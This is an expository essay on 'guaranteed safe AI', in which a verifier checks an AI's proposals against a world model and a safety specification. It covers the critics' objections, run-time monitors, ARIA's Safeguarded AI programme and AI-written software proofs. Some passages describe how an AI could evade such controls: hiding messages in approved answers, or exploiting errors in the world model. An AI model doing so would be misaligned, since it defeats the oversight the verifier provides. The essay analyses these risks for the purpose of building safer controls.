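The checks described so far cover limited sets of actions, such as payments, file changes and braking. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, which would check the output of AI that runs power grids, manages supply chains or designs DNA. The AI can be a black box, but its output takes effect only if a separate program shows that the consequences will be acceptable.

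The group includes Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2018 survey on learning inside solvers. The group argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. It compares AI with bridges. By its figures, about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut that rate to below 0.4%.

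### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling in a vaccine store. The design has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. Here, it states that the store warms by at most 0.5°C per minute with the cooler off, however often people open the door, and does not warm with the cooler on.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Here, the temperature must never exceed 8°C.
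- The *verifier* checks the AI's proposal against the other two parts and returns a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation.

The store is at 5°C, and the AI proposes turning off the cooler for four minutes to save electricity. The temperature can reach at most 7°C, so the verifier approves. It would reject a seven-minute shutoff, because the temperature could reach 8.5°C.

Each part has a counterpart in a solver:

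| Guaranteed safe AI | Solver | Sudoku example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Encoding of the problem | A variable is true if a certain digit is in a certain cell |
| Safety specification | Constraints | No row, column or box repeats a digit |
| Proof or bound from the verifier | Certificate | A completed grid, or a proof that none exists |

The match is weakest for the world model. An encoding can capture Sudoku exactly because the rules define the puzzle, but the figure of 0.5°C per minute is a claim about a building and could be false.

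Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to a model proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the verdicts of human judges to a complete formal statement of what people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read, and only the top three of the 11 verifier levels count as strong. One system can mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

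### What if the world model is uncertain?

A world model can support a guarantee without making exact predictions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) says that the model should be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. The model of the vaccine store gives only an upper limit on how fast the store can warm, without predicting when someone will open the door. The starting temperature can be uncertain too. If the thermometer may be wrong by half a degree, the verifier assumes 5.5°C and still approves the four-minute proposal.

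The same method can cover people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest describing a set of things people might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres to stop, while people nearby may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1.25 metres, it will have stopped before anyone can touch it, so its designers don't need to predict where people will walk.

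However, a cautious model can make the system useless. In a crowded corridor, the robot might never move. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because a reader might use its advice to do harm, so a verifier would have to reject almost every answer. Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, does not recommend the approach for chatbots.

The model may also simply be wrong. If the chance of this is at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

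$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the chance of error were 1 in 10,000 each hour, the vaccine store's guarantee would have only about a 42% chance of holding for a year. Raising that to 99% would require cutting the hourly chance of error to about 1 in 870,000.

An AI that searches for good plans could do worse than the formula suggests, because it may find the situations in which the model is wrong, just as optimisers exploit a checker's mistakes. An error rate measured in ordinary operation would not apply in those situations.

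Critics also point out that guarantees may be possible only over short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful, because the system can switch to a safe mode unless the verifier renews its approval. The vaccine store's guarantee would have about a 99.8% chance of holding for one day. But renewing it daily for a year would leave the same 42% chance of it holding throughout, unless people use the renewals to compare the model with reality and correct it.

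### Has the problem only moved into the model?

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that the three-part design leaves the safety problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software testing tool and likes formal verification, but would rather spend the effort on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

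Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, similarly argues that proofs apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, so they do not guarantee what the world will do. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but not that the landing would succeed.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is an advantage, but the assumptions may still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because the AI's predictions could come from a network that no person can audit. A plan also requires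 accurate predictions only about the events it relies on, while a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm.

Both sides use threat models, but they disagree about whether to add a proof. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that translates programs from one language to another, where the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a threat model of what an attacker can do. A proof is valuable here because the attacker's options are well defined. It would add much less to a list of ways an AI might manipulate people, since nobody knows whether the list is complete.

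### Monitoring the model's assumptions

Ammann's other answer is to check the model during operation. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and if the two differ, a fallback controller takes over. Suppose someone wedges open the door of the vaccine store on a very hot day, and the store warms by 0.9°C per minute. Four minutes without cooling would take it to 8.6°C. After one minute, the monitor measures 5.9°C. The model allows at most 5.5°C, so the fallback controller takes over and turns on the cooler.

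This works because the temperature is easy to measure and rises slowly, and because the cooler is strong enough even in conditions missing from the model. A monitor would be much less likely to correct a misleading public announcement, whose effects could spread before anyone measured them.

In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called run-time monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the proof's conclusions depend on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. But it fairly criticizes the word "guaranteed", since safety then depends on noticing a wrong model in time. Another commenter, who works on the approach, regards it as one imperfect layer of protection among several and suggested this makes its name a misnomer.

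The table sets out some other objections.

| Objection | Reply | How far the reply goes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks are too large to verify | The verifier checks the network's outputs, not the network | It answers the objection if every output passes through the verifier |
| An AI could hide a message in an approved answer | Require a proof that the answer is the only correct one | It works for tasks with a single correct answer |
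| A proof may not describe the machine in front of the user | Use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware | It can show that nobody has changed the design, but manufacturing faults still need inspection |
| Anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by running it in a loop | Let the AI affect the world only through a gate that checks proofs | It works only where people keep the gate in place |

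How much an AI can hide in its output depends on the task. An AI solving a Sudoku with one solution can only give that solution or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit. An email can have a vast number of acceptable wordings, so the choice among them can carry far more. When requiring a unique answer is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting the information in the choice. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit such restrictions, but the discussion did not settle this.

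### What would a DNA synthesiser have to prove?

The dispute over DNA depends largely on what the proof is supposed to show. Laboratories use synthesisers to make DNA from a written sequence, and someone could order the sequence of a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that nobody should expect provably safe synthesisers, because predicting how harmful a virus is would require a molecular simulation of an entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

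Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper and an earlier proposal that Hatfield-Dodds was criticising, replied that nobody had proposed such a proof. He said a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make anything else. Between these extremes, Ammann proposes asking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell.

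| Question | What the proof has to cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sequence on an approved list? | The synthesiser's software and hardware | Whether the board was right to approve it |
| Is it one of certain known pathogens? | The same, plus a rule for recognising altered versions | New pathogens |
| Could its proteins help a virus enter a human cell? | Interactions between viral proteins and proteins on the cell's surface | Other kinds of harm, such as toxins |
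| Could it harm people in any way? | Human biology and every possible use | Nothing, but nobody can build the model |

The approved list turns the proof into an engineering problem and leaves the biological judgement to the board. However, researchers cannot make a new sequence until the board approves it.

The cell-entry test is much harder. If a virus has 30 proteins and a human cell's surface has 3,000, the test has to consider 90,000 pairs. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1 harmless pair in 100,000, it would raise an average of 0.9 false alarms per harmless virus. It would also flag useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work. Ammann acknowledges this drawback and suggests permitting flagged sequences if scientists have an antibody that neutralises the protein, but says the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

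The critics' objection therefore holds for a general proof that DNA is harmless, but not for an approved list. Dalrymple and colleagues' paper can be read as proposing either. It mentions synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but it also describes an AI that would keep a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" below a set limit.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, started a £59 million programme to develop these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. According to the programme's current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

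In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a strand of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for the gatekeeper system and moved its £18 million into software tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for *cyber-physical* systems, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity its first priority. The thesis also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, says that AI progress has also disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. This supports the objection that a gate protects only those who use it.

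As of December 2026, ARIA is funding tools that let large numbers of AI agents write verified models and programs. It is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Existing cyber-physical projects will run to their planned end. The team on one of them interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in 2027, and Dalrymple advises it.

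The change does not show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible, since ARIA gave other reasons for it. But Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The programme is now less likely to provide one outside software. The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. It also says that as AI takes over the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

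### Do cheaper proofs answer the critics?

Verification used to be too expensive for most software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this because a proof checker catches a language model's mistakes.

The evidence since then is strong. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

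The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. The proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which passes an input to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not cover all of these inputs, because there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ of them. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

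The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody could review that much by hand, so users have to rely on the proof checker and on the statement of what Claude proved.

This largely defeats the objection that verification takes too much expert labour to use at scale, at least for software. In early 2025, the only evidence Ammann could offer against that objection was rising benchmark scores and a forecast.

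The project is a much weaker answer to Dickson, who had already granted that AI would help with proofs and saw the main difficulty in modelling and specification. Claude's task needed little of either. "Does not crash" is almost the same specification for every program, so nobody had to work out what each library's users want. A library that decoded every image as a blank square could still meet that specification. The world model described a RISC-V processor running Linux, both of which people designed and documented. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for making general-purpose AI safe.

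AI could still make physical models easier to build. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find counterexamples while people check the results. But someone has to measure how fast a vaccine store warms, because a proof cannot establish that. Models learned from data have a further weakness. In Zou's driving example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing how the risk would change if visibility worsened during a journey.

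Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, one of Ammann's examples, shows that a simulation can work well without providing a guarantee. Its designers represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but the simulation's error has no proven limit.

### How strong a guarantee does each domain allow?

| Domain | Strongest guarantee in reach | What it depends on | What it leaves open |
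|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A proof for every input within stated limits | Models of the processor and operating system, and the specification | Any behaviour the specification does not mention |
| Engineered machines | A proof that holds within stated physical limits, with a monitor and a fallback | Measurements, such as braking strength | Conditions outside those limits |
| Biology | Exact control over which known sequences a machine can make | An approved list and secure equipment | The effects of new sequences |
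| Human institutions | Exact control over recorded actions, such as payments | Accurate records and complete mediation | How people respond |

Software allows the strongest guarantees, because people design both the program and the machine it runs on, followed by physical machines. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule for a whole machine can be easier to write than rules for its parts. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a safe distance from pedestrians, although nobody can formally define what counts as recognising a pedestrian in an image. The rule still helps only if the car's sensors detect the pedestrian.

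In biology and human institutions, exact guarantees are possible mainly where a question about effects can be replaced with one about a list or a record. Ammann considers the approach less suitable when the outcome depends on what individuals do and their differences do not average out. A bank can predict total withdrawals on an ordinary day without knowing what any one customer will do, but the prediction fails if a rumour leads all its customers to withdraw their money at once.

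For scientific models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, Ammann's programme thesis suggests that verification may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. A proof could show that an epidemic model never counts the same person as both healthy and infected, but not that its forecast for next month is right.
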